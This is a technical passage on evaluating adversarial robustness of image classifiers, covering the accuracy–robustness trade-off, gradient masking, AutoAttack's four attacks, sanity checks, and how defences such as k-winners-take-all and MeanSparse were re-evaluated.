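Raising β from 3 to 6 lowers boundary error and raises clean error on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, boundary error falls by 3.04 points and clean error rises by 1.09, so error under attack falls by 1.95 points. On Restricted ImageNet, boundary error falls by 1.68 points and clean error rises by 1.83, so error under attack rises by 0.15 points. The attack took ten steps of ε/5, just enough to cross the 2ε range, so the true boundary errors are probably higher.

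### Attack success rate

Some papers report the attack success rate instead of the error under attack. It is the percentage of initially correct images that the attack turns into mistakes. Suppose a network misclassifies 1,500 of 10,000 clean images, and an attack causes mistakes on 3,400 more:

- Clean error is 1,500 / 10,000 = 15%.
- Error under attack is (1,500 + 3,400) / 10,000 = 49%.
- Attack success rate is 3,400 / 8,500 = 40%.

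With all three as percentages, the conversion is

$$\text{attack success rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{error under attack} - \text{clean error}}{100 - \text{clean error}}$$

Error under attack and attack success rate are equal only when the clean error is zero or the error under attack is 100%. *RobustBlack* uses the success rate because error under attack also depends on clean accuracy. But the success rate divides by the number of clean images classified correctly, which can make a worse network look better. If a second network gets 3,000 clean images wrong and the attack causes mistakes on 2,450 of the other 7,000, its attack success rate is 35%, lower than the first network's 40%. Yet its clean error is 30% and its error under attack is 54.5%, both higher than the first network's.

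The definition also varies between papers. Zimmerli and colleagues and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divide by the number of initially correct images, whereas *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* divides by all images. In the example above, dividing by all images would give 34%, or 49% if the 1,500 images that were already misclassified also count as successes.

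### Why one number is not enough

RobustBench lists a normally trained WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual number of filters per layer. Its error on CIFAR-10 is 5.22% on clean images and 100% under AutoAttack. A program that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image has an error of 90% with or without an attack, and an attack success rate of zero. Clean error alone therefore favours the network, while error under attack or attack success rate alone favours the program.

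Good networks can also be hard to rank. The leaderboard, as of April 2026, includes two adversarially trained networks that both use the WideResNet-28-10 architecture and 20 million extra training images from a generative model:

| Training method | Clean error (%) | Error under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss | 7.84 | 32.27 |
| Better diffusion models | 7.56 | 32.69 |

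The first network makes 28 more mistakes on the 10,000 clean images and 42 fewer under attack. If a share $q$ of the images a system receives are attacked, its overall error is $(1-q)$ times the clean error plus $q$ times the error under attack. The two networks tie at $q = 0.4$, so the first has the lower overall error only if attackers alter more than 40% of the images. Both differences are small enough that retraining the networks might reverse them.

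A network's clean error and error under attack do not show how much clean accuracy it lost in becoming robust, because that depends on how well a normally trained network would do. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks had a clean error 7.59 points higher on average, and 7.92 points higher in the 41 cases where the architecture matched exactly. The difference also depends on which baseline is used. Bunzel uses a clean error of 4.0% for a normally trained WideResNet-28-10, while the one on RobustBench has 5.22%. The clean error of the two networks in the table is 3.6 to 3.8 points higher than the first baseline and 2.3 to 2.6 points higher than the second.

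### Is the trade-off inherent?

Adversarial training usually raises clean error, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the classification task itself can force a choice between low clean error and low robust error. Others blame too little data, networks that are too simple, or the training methods.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) gives the best-known argument for an inherent trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, a proof on artificial data. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time, and many weak features, each shifted only slightly towards the class on average. Averaging the weak features gives a clean error below 1%, but an attacker who moves each one by twice its average shift, in the opposite direction, makes it look as if it came from the other class.

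The two classes are plus and minus. After the attack, a plus input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like a clean minus input with a wrong strong feature. Only 5% of clean minus inputs have a wrong strong feature, and a classifier with a clean error of 1% can label at most a fifth of them plus. It must therefore misclassify at least four-fifths of the attacked plus inputs whose strong feature is correct. By the theorem, its robust error is at least 81%, however much training data it has. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an error of 5% both with and without the attack.

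The proof shows that such a trade-off can exist, but Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue that photographs do not resemble the data in the proof. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly seven times the attack budget of 0.031. A classifier that assigned every altered image to the class of the nearest training image would therefore make no mistakes on the training images, with or without an attack.

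But this classifier has to know the original images in advance. A new test image may be far from the training images of other classes and just as far from those of its own. The measurement shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists for these images, but not that a network could learn it from the training set. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not automatically extend to every image the classes could contain.

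Their experiments suggest that poor generalisation is a large part of the problem. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean error was 0.16% on training images and 16.49% on test images. Under PGD-10, the figures were 6.55% and 56.49%. Dropout switches off random units during training. Adding it to TRADES with β = 6 lowered test error from 15.54% to 15.31% on clean images and from 51.42% to 47.68% under attack. Adding it to standard adversarial training lowered clean error by 1.69 points but raised error under attack by 0.44 points.

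*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how a shortage of data can produce a trade-off even when a perfect classifier exists. Suppose an output equals the first of two input numbers, and the training data contain no information about how either number affects the output. A method that prefers small weights gives both inputs a weight of 0. Now add one correct example, in which the input (1, 1) gives the output 1. The method changes both weights to 0.5, which is closer to the true weight of 1 for the first input but further from the true weight of 0 for the second. If the second input has more than three times the variance of the first, the average squared error on ordinary data goes up. With enough data, the method would learn the true weights.

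In a CIFAR-10 experiment, a normally trained network labelled 500,000 unlabelled images, which were then added to the adversarial training data. The PGD attack took 20 steps with ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean error (%) | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 99.2 |
| Ordinary, extra images | 3.6 | 99.7 |
| Adversarial | 12.7 | 54.2 |
| Adversarial, extra images | 8.2 | 41.5 |
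| TRADES | 16.0 | 44.6 |
| TRADES, extra images | 10.3 | 36.9 |

The extra images lowered both errors for both adversarial methods and shrank the gap in clean error between ordinary and adversarial training from 7.9 points to 4.6, so part of the trade-off came from a lack of data. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the gap narrows as the number of labelled images grows, and they suggest that it would vanish with infinite data. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training can lower clean error when data are scarce but raises it when they are plentiful. Neither experiment can show what happens with far more data than it used.

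Network complexity may also matter. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which each input value is +1 or −1 and matches the class 51% of the time. Adding up thousands of values gives the right class almost every time, but an attacker who can shift each value by 0.5 can reverse the sign of the total. Rounding each value back to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack. A linear classifier cannot round, so the trade-off in this example affects only simple classifiers.

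Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved a more general result for two classes and classifiers of unlimited complexity. Under certain conditions on the data, the decision boundary of the most robust classifier is within a constant times √ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary, or a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth. The result limits how far the boundary moves but doesn't limit how much clean error rises. For finite data, the guarantee requires the number of images to grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that is about $10^{6900}$ images, so the theorem is of little use for networks that anyone can train.

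The leaderboard gives practical evidence that much of the trade-off is not inherent. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained has a clean error of 12.86% and an AutoAttack error of 55.96%. The best network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which is larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, has errors of 6.32% and 26.29%. Both errors roughly halved, so the early networks were not at the limit. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still calls the trade-off inherent to adversarial training, though it proposes a way to lower both errors at once.

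Some mistakes may be unavoidable at this budget, however. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that error under attack will level off near 10% however large the networks and datasets become. They then had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. From the results, they judged that 727 images no longer fitted their original labels, including some that had come to look like a different class. Excluding all 727 lowers the network's error under attack from 26.29% to 20.51%.

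This is compatible with the wide separation between CIFAR-10 classes, since the distance between two photos does not determine what a person sees in an altered copy of one of them. If an altered photo of a horse looks like a deer, a network that still classifies it as a horse may also misclassify some real deer. The rating study was small and the raters knew its purpose, so 727 is a rough estimate.

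## Gradient masking and the attacks that check for it

PGD finds an adversarial example only if the gradient leads towards one. Under gradient masking, the gradient does not lead towards the adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget, so the measured error under attack is low even though the robust error is high.

Gradient masking was once very common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not.

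### Why gradients become useless

Some defences pass the image through a discontinuous operation. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that record which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.39 all become three ones followed by seven zeros. The derivative is therefore zero except at the thresholds, where it does not exist, so the attacker cannot use it to choose a perturbation. But an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can raise a value from 0.38 to 0.41, which turns the fourth entry into a one. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's derivative with that of a similar smooth function, and the error rose to 100%.

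Randomness can have the same effect. If a defence alters the image at random before every classification, each PGD step uses the gradient for a different random draw, so successive steps partly cancel out. An attacker can counter this by averaging several gradients computed at the same point. Averaging 20 gradients, Croce and Hein measured an error of 81.8% on the randomised defence ME-Net, for which the original paper had reported 59.2%.

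Gradients can also vanish in a network with no unusual parts, simply because its class scores are far apart. Write $z_i$ for the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ for the probability that the network computes from it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct class $y$ is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

When the correct class has a large lead, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every term of the gradient is close to zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still works when the gradient is small. But if the gradient for a pixel rounds to exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the step leaves that pixel unchanged.

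*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a network that classifies ballot bubbles as marked or blank. For one image the two class scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about $3\times10^{-43}$, but the 32-bit arithmetic returned zero, which made the whole gradient zero. A similar image had scores of 18.5 and −18.1. Its wrong-class probability was about $10^{-16}$, and its gradient was not zero.

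Adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking if the training attack is too weak. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the one-step fast gradient sign method. A network trained on it may end up with misleading gradients around each image and then withstand one-step attacks almost perfectly. This is one reason they advise against testing a network only with the attack used to train it.

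### Why more steps may not help

If the gradient is exactly zero at the starting point, PGD never moves the image, so a thousand steps test the same image as one. Restarts then only add random noise, which seldom causes misclassification. A plot of error against the number of steps would be flat, as it would for an attack that had converged.

Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues using cross-entropy, a budget of 0.031, 100 steps and five restarts. They tried ordinary PGD at three step sizes, PGD with momentum at the same step sizes, and Auto-PGD. All seven versions gave an error of 21.06%, only 2.4 points above the clean error of 18.70%, whereas AutoAttack gave 59.78%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant was enough to make the gradients useful again, without changing any of its predictions.

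### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that tend to fail on different networks, and combined their results by the per-image rule.

**Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. When given more steps, it takes large steps for longer, so the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

**Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss** replaces cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, which are also known as logits:

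$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $m$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The numerator is $m$ minus the score of the correct class, so the loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the input.

Suppose the correct class scores 10 and two wrong classes score 7 and 2. The correct class leads by 3 and the gap between first and third is 8, so the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which here is minus the lead divided by the gap, is −3/8. Multiplying all the scores by 40 gives a lead of 120 and a gap of 320, so the loss is still −3/8. Both sets of scores give the same prediction, so a good test should treat them alike, but cross-entropy does not. With the first set, the probability of the best wrong class is about 5% and the cross-entropy gradient is usable. With the second,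 it is about $10^{-52}$, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computed gradient is zero.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which puts one chosen wrong class in the numerator and slightly changes the denominator. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the unaltered image, which on CIFAR-10 is every wrong class. Croce and Hein compared the targeted and untargeted forms on 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the targeted form found more mistakes on 35 of them.

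**FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It uses the gradients of the scores directly, without a loss function, to estimate where the boundary between the correct class and a target class lies. It, too, tries nine target classes.

**Square Attack** uses no gradients, so masked gradients cannot misdirect its search. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps a change if it moves the network's output scores closer to a mistake. On an ordinary network, it needs many more tries than a gradient attack.

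The table gives the errors that Croce and Hein measured with each attack on five CIFAR-10 networks. The budget is 0.031 for the Atzmon network and 8/255 for the rest.

| Network | Clean error | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.86 | 55.25 | 55.72 | 55.25 | 46.90 | 55.96 |
| Zhang and Wang | 10.02 | 35.58 | 62.71 | 61.52 | 40.88 | 63.36 |
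| Atzmon and colleagues | 18.70 | 20.33 | 58.84 | 59.27 | 52.01 | 59.78 |
| Pang and colleagues | 6.48 | 10.52 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 64.18 | 100.00 |
| Chan and colleagues | 6.21 | 97.94 | 99.47 | 41.87 | 28.57 | 99.74 |

On the Mądry network, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other, and Square Attack finds fewer mistakes. The Pang network looks almost perfectly robust under the cross-entropy attack, but the other two gradient attacks cause a mistake on every image. On the Chan network, the cross-entropy attack works well, while FAB misses more than half of the mistakes. Targeted DLR had the smallest worst-case gap in the full set of tests, never falling more than 12 points behind the best attack.

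For all but one of 49 networks from published defences, AutoAttack gave a higher error than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the networks and more than 30 for eight.

### What AutoAttack costs

For an image that withstands every attack, AutoAttack runs 100 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 900 with targeted DLR and 900 steps of FAB, plus 5,000 forward passes for Square Attack. If each gradient step is one forward and one backward pass, and both take the same amount of compute, the total is 8,800 passes. A single run of PGD-50 needs 100, so AutoAttack takes about 88 times as much compute.

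In practice the ratio is lower, because a test can stop attacking an image once one attack succeeds. On the Mądry network, more than half of the images drop out before the targeted attacks begin. If both tests also skip the images the network gets wrong without an attack, AutoAttack takes roughly 45 times as many passes as PGD-50. That is manageable for a final test but slow during training, which helps to explain why papers still report short PGD runs.

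### The feature-scattering network

Zhang and Wang (2019) trained a WideResNet-28-10 with feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training that alters the training images without using their labels. They reported 39.4% error under attack. In Croce and Hein's comparison described earlier, PGD with cross-entropy gave errors between 32.6% and 42.7% across three step sizes. AutoAttack gave 63.4% error.

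Whether this network is better than the Mądry network depends on the attack. Its error is 22 points lower under PGD at ε/4 but 7.4 points higher under AutoAttack.

Cross-entropy PGD raises the error far above the clean error of 10.0%, so this network, unlike the Atzmon network, does not have zero gradients everywhere. Changing one part of the attack at a time shows why it missed other errors. Replacing cross-entropy with the untargeted DLR loss, while keeping the step size at 2ε, raises the error under PGD from 42.7% to 53.4%, or about 1,070 more of the 10,000 test images. The choice of target matters about as much. Auto-PGD gives 51.0% with the untargeted DLR loss and five restarts, and 62.7% with the nine targets.

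An untargeted attack follows the steepest increase in the loss. On this network, it often seems to stop at a point where the image is still correctly classified, even though the attack could have reached a different wrong class. An attack that tries each wrong class in turn does not depend on picking the right one at the start. Even the best of the three cross-entropy runs missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found for about 2,070 images, and more steps with the same loss probably would not recover most of them.

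Two results suggested gradient masking even without the DLR loss. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, gave an error of 40.9%, compared with 33.2% from PGD with step size ε/4. PGD was also most effective at a step size so large that it behaves more like a random search.

### Sanity checks

Carlini and colleagues turn such signs into checks that any researcher can run. These checks follow from the definition of robust error, so a failed check means the attack missed adversarial examples.

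- **Error should rise with the number of steps, then level off.** An attack of many steps should do at least as well as a one-step attack. Once the attack has converged, doubling the steps should find nothing new.
- **Error should rise with ε.** Every change that a small budget allows is also allowed under a larger one, so the robust error cannot fall as the budget grows.
- **An unlimited budget should bring the error to 100%.** If the attacker may change pixels as much as they like, they can swap the picture for one of another class. Even at half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing.
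- **Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient attacks.** An attacker who sees the gradients knows everything that a gradient-free attacker knows and more. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image, since two attacks with the same average may succeed on different images.

Athalye and colleagues add that random sampling, even with 100,000 or more tries per image, should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none.

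Mahmood and colleagues' ballot study shows several of these checks failing at once. They trained undefended classifiers on 40×50-pixel greyscale scans of ballot bubbles. These are research models, not ones used in real vote-counting machines. They trained one ResNet-20 only on blank and filled bubbles, and a second also on artificial marks near the borderline between the two. They then ran Auto-PGD on 1,000 bubble images that each network had classified correctly, first with cross-entropy and then with a score-gap loss. The score-gap loss is the numerator of DLR alone, because DLR's denominator needs a third class score and this problem has only two classes.

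| ε (units of 1/255) | Bubbles only, cross-entropy | Bubbles only, score gap | With borderline marks, cross-entropy | With borderline marks, score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.6 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 35.3 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 35.3 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 35.5 | 100.0 |
| 255 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 35.6 | 100.0 |

An attacker with a budget of 255/255 can replace the whole image, yet Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss caused no mistakes on the first network. Ordinary PGD and PGD with momentum also caused none, while a one-step attack at the same budget gave an error of 100%. On the second network, the error under cross-entropy fell from 83.2% to 35.6% as the budget grew. With the score-gap loss, the errors of both networks change with the budget as expected.

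The cause was the rounding described earlier. In a separate test of the first network, all 1,000 bubble images had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step of PGD. The two losses agree on this network at the usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, so the fault showed only at larger ones. The study also shows that masking can appear in a network that nobody tried to defend, so a comparison of two plain architectures needs these checks as much as a test of a new defence does.

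Passing the checks does not prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that some useless defences would pass every check.

### What a fixed test cannot settle

AutoAttack is useful for comparing networks because it runs the same four attacks on each one and needs no tuning. Because the attacks are fixed, it can overestimate the robustness of a network whose design defeats all four. Croce and Hein describe it as a minimum test for new defences.

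RobustBench's leaderboard has a column that marks networks on which AutoAttack may be unreliable, although many of the older entries are marked only "Unknown". Another column lists the highest known error from any attack within the same budget. This error is higher than the AutoAttack error for 16 of the 99 CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, and for 11 of those the difference is at most 0.13 points.

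The other five networks all have a component that standard adversarially trained networks lack. Two use MeanSparse, an operation added after training, and one uses the k-winners-take-all activation function. Another mixes the outputs of two networks, and the last is the network with a differential-equation block from the previous section. Their differences range from 0.4 to 11.1 points. AutoAttack therefore seems dependable for standard convolutional networks and less dependable for networks with unusual components. However, the two figures also agree when nobody has tried a stronger attack, so agreement alone doesn't show that AutoAttack is accurate.

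To test an unusual network properly, a researcher needs an adaptive attack, one designed for that network's defence. The researcher assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, asks why existing attacks might fail on it, and designs an attack that avoids those failures. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper on a defence, and think results against attacks that ignore the defence are of very limited use.

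Researchers find it hard to evaluate their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes successful attacks on thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. For each defence, the evaluators read the paper and source code and formed hypotheses about weak points. They then looked for a loss that gradient descent could optimise, and revised it after each attempt. They do not conclude that the techniques are worthless, since a defence can be weaker than reported and still be better than none.

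Adaptive attacks complicate comparisons because the result depends on the skill and effort of the person who designs them. One network may have a higher error than another because someone worked harder to break it. Athalye and colleagues also point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

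## Activation functions that resisted only weak attacks

The attacker's gradient passes through the activation function, so a new activation function can lower the measured error without making the network more robust. At least two published designs, k-winners-take-all and MeanSparse, looked more robust than the networks they were meant to improve until researchers used attacks that didn't rely on the designs' own gradients. An older design, ReluDecay, looks much more robust or slightly less robust than ReLU, depending on the attack.

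### ReluDecay on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, ran an early test of activation functions under attack. They trained Inception v3, an ImageNet network, on a mix of clean images and images from a one-step attack that pushes each picture towards the class the network considers least likely. They then repeated the training with five other functions in place of ReLU, three of them versions of ReluDecay:

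$$\mathrm{ReluDecay}_{\beta}(x)=\frac{\max(x,0)}{1+\beta\,\max(x,0)^2}$$

The constant β sets the input at which the function starts to fall. With β = 0.1, the output peaks at 1.58 for an input of 3.16, then falls to 0.91 for an input of 10. The slope there is −0.07, whereas ReLU's is 1, so units with large inputs pass very little gradient back to the attacker.

The test used two multi-step attacks. The basic iterative method is PGD without the random start. The least-likely-class method instead raises the probability of the least likely class, and any wrong prediction counts as an error. Both attacks took steps of 1/255, five at ε = 4/255 and 20 at ε = 16/255. The table gives the error in per cent.

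| Activation function | Clean | Basic, 4/255 | Basic, 16/255 | Least likely, 4/255 | Least likely, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 22.5 | 76.8 | 79.0 | 92.0 | 98.4 |
| ReLU capped at 6 | 22.3 | 73.9 | 76.8 | 86.3 | 98.1 |
| ReluDecay, β = 0.001 | 22.0 | 72.8 | 75.9 | 87.4 | 98.2 |
| ReluDecay, β = 0.01 | 22.6 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 88.8 | 98.4 |
| ReluDecay, β = 0.1 | 24.7 | 79.4 | 84.8 | 74.2 | 97.6 |
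| tanh | 25.5 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 93.4 | 99.1 |

At 4/255, ReluDecay with β = 0.1 looks by far the best under the least-likely-class attack, with an error 17.8 points below ReLU's. Under the basic attack, its error is 2.6 points above ReLU's. If each network is judged by the higher of its two errors, ReluDecay is still 12.6 points better (79.4% against 92.0%).

But five steps is a very short attack. A pixel value needs four steps to reach the edge of its range, so a single step in the wrong direction leaves it short. Wrong steps are probably more common on a network whose activation function slopes both up and down. At 16/255, with 20 steps, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points, but both networks misclassify nearly every image at that setting, so the lead could not be large. It is unclear from these figures whether ReluDecay made the network more robust or only slower to attack.

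Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 barely raised the error under the basic attack, from 78.6% to 79.5% on the network with β = 0.01 and from 78.5% to 79.0% on the ReLU network. The least-likely-class attack reached 98.4% on both networks, so the basic attack had missed adversarial examples for at least 9,700 of the 50,000 validation images on the ReLU network. A normally trained Inception v3 had a similar plateau, with errors of 74.1% under the basic attack and 99.3% under the least-likely-class attack, so neither the activation function nor the adversarial training caused the plateau.

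Kurakin and colleagues also attacked two copies of Inception v3 with ReLU and one with ELU, on 1,000 images at 16/255. The ELU network had the highest error under the one-step fast gradient sign method (70% against 65% and 66%) but the lowest under the basic attack (74% against 78% and 79%). All three networks had 99% or 100% error under the least-likely-class attack. Whether ELU appeared to hurt, help or make no difference therefore depended on the attack.

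### How k-winners-take-all blocks the gradient

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposes k-winners-take-all as a defence that deliberately destroys the gradient, whereas ReluDecay only weakens it as a side effect. The aim was to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated", meaning that they still exist but gradient attacks can't find them.

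The function acts on a whole layer at once. It keeps the $k$ largest of the layer's $N$ outputs and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Layers differ in size, so the designer chooses a fraction γ, usually 0.1 or 0.2, and sets $k$ to γN, rounded down, where N is the number of outputs in the layer. A layer of 32 maps, each 28×28, has 25,088 outputs, and with γ = 0.1 it keeps 2,508 of them.

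Suppose a layer outputs 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50, $k$ is 1, and a unit in the next layer weights these values by 3, −3 and 0. The activation keeps only the 2.00, so the unit computes 6.00. If the attacker raises the second output by 0.02, it becomes the winner and the unit computes −6.03. With ReLU, the same change would move the unit from 0.03 to −0.03. The gradient at the starting point does not reflect the jump, because it describes the network only while the set of winners stays the same.

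Xiao and colleagues proved that such jumps are everywhere. Take a layer with $l$ outputs, $m$ inputs and random weights. If $l$ is at least of the order of

$$\frac{m}{\gamma\tau}\log\frac{m}{\gamma\tau}$$

then, with probability at least $1-2^{-m}$, the set of winners at an input $x$ differs from the set at every input $x'$ whose squared sideways distance from $x$, divided by $\|x\|^2$, is τ or more. Sideways distance leaves out any change that only scales the whole input, since scaling does not change which outputs are largest. A wider layer satisfies the condition for a smaller τ, so even tiny changes to the image reshuffle the winners.

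The jumps do little harm to training, which also relies on gradients but takes them with respect to the weights. A second theorem shows that in a wide enough layer, different training images have entirely separate sets of winners, so the network can fit each image almost independently. The loss also adds up over many images, so a jump on one of them barely changes the total.

A network whose output jumps at every small change to its input is hard to search by gradient, but neither theorem shows that the network still classifies the changed images correctly.

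### The first tests

Xiao and colleagues tested their function on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031. All three networks in the table are adversarially trained ResNet-18s. The C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack and DeepFool both search for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The last column shows the highest error from any one attack, including a few not shown in the table.

| Activation function | Clean | PGD-40 | C&W | DeepFool | Highest |
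|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.5 | 53.7 | 56.4 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| k-winners-take-all, γ = 0.2 | 18.6 | 51.6 | 47.3 | 33.9 | 52.6 |
| k-winners-take-all, γ = 0.1 | 21.1 | 48.6 | 35.6 | 29.6 | 49.3 |

With γ = 0.1, replacing ReLU lowered the PGD error by 5.1 points and the highest error by 7.1 points, but raised the clean error by 4.6 points. The same pattern held on DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-22-10, and with other methods of adversarial training. It even held without adversarial training, where the PGD error was 100% with ReLU and 86.7% with the new function.

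The PGD attack took 40 steps of 0.003, enough to cross the allowed range almost twice. It therefore meets the reach condition from the section on PGD, and its weakness has another cause. One sign of this weakness is that the results of the three attacks in the table lie within 3.2 points of one another on the ReLU network but 19 points apart on the network with γ = 0.1. C&W found more mistakes than PGD on the ReLU network but 13 points fewer on the other, which suggests that the new function disrupted the attacks to different degrees.

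Xiao and colleagues checked for gradient masking, which had undone earlier defences. Attack images made on an independently trained copy of the network caused an error of only 32.8% on the original, less than PGD did, so gradient attacks still seemed to be the stronger test. They also considered the replacement derivative that broke thermometer encoding, but they knew of no smooth function close enough to k-winners-take-all and expected the approximation errors to accumulate from layer to layer.

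### How the re-evaluation broke it

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-tests two of the ResNet-18s with γ = 0.1, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The evaluators first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated during the attack without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

They then moved away from individual images in a random direction and plotted the network's scores. The scores stayed roughly constant over a short distance, jumped to a new level, held there and jumped again, all within changes of 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient is correct on each plateau but gives no information about the next one. A PGD step of 0.003 is three times as long as the whole stretch they plotted, so each step lands beyond the plateau where its gradient was computed.

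A one-dimensional example shows how to get round this. Suppose that, as a pixel value increases, the loss falls with slope −1 over each stretch of 0.01 and then jumps up by 0.02. The gradient is −1 wherever it exists, so PGD lowers the pixel value. But the loss is 0.1 higher at a point 0.1 further up, so comparing the loss at those two points shows that the attack should raise the pixel value.

The evaluators applied much the same method to all pixel values at once. At each step, they estimated the average slope around the current image from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the perturbation budget. After 100 steps, the error was 100% on the network with ordinary training and 99.84% on the adversarially trained one. Xiao and colleagues had measured errors of about 87% and 50%, respectively.

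The function made adversarial training worse, since the same network with ReLU had an error of 56.4% in the original tests. The likely reason is that Xiao and colleagues generated their training images with eight steps of PGD, which depends on the same broken gradient. If this attack fails to find the changes that cause mistakes, the network never learns to withstand them. The evaluators found the same problem in several other defences that combine a new component with adversarial training.

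They also explain why the original check for gradient masking found none. Attack images transfer well only between networks that are nearly identical internally, and two networks with the same architecture but different starting weights can differ greatly. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed on fewer than half of the images, so they could not disprove the original claim that about 50% of images withstand attack.

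The averaging attack uses two million random perturbations for each image, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Attacks that need less computation are enough to show much of the problem. RobustBench lists a DenseNet-121 with k-winners-take-all whose error is 20.72% on clean images and 81.50% under AutoAttack. One run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy plus 30 restarts of Square Attack raised the error to 92.60%. Xiao and colleagues reported errors under attack of 47.6% and 50.4% for their two adversarially trained DenseNet-121s, though the leaderboard's network may not be one of these.

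AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, but runs it only once. The extra restarts probably helped so much because, when a network's output changes sharply with small changes in the input, each new random search has another chance of finding an input that the network misclassifies. On the ResNet-18 in the PGD section, by contrast, going from one restart to 20 raised the error by only 0.4 points.

### MeanSparse

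k-winners-take-all is an extreme design, and AutoAttack was already enough to cast doubt on it. MeanSparse, from 2024, is much milder, and AutoAttack's result made it look like a real improvement.

MeanSparse adds an operator next to the activation functions of a network that has already finished adversarial training. The operator replaces a value with its channel's average if the two differ by less than a threshold, and otherwise leaves the value unchanged. With an average of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.2, an output of 1.15 becomes 1.0 and one of 1.3 stays the same. The MeanSparse paper argues that small variations around the average contribute little to correct classification but carry much of an attacker's perturbation, so removing them should weaken the attack more than it reduces accuracy.

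The argument is plausible, and clean error stays almost the same. But the operator's output is constant between 0.8 and 1.2, so its derivative there is zero and a standard gradient attack gets no signal from any value in that band. An attacker can still change the network's output by pushing a value out of the band, but can't use the gradient to find which values to push.

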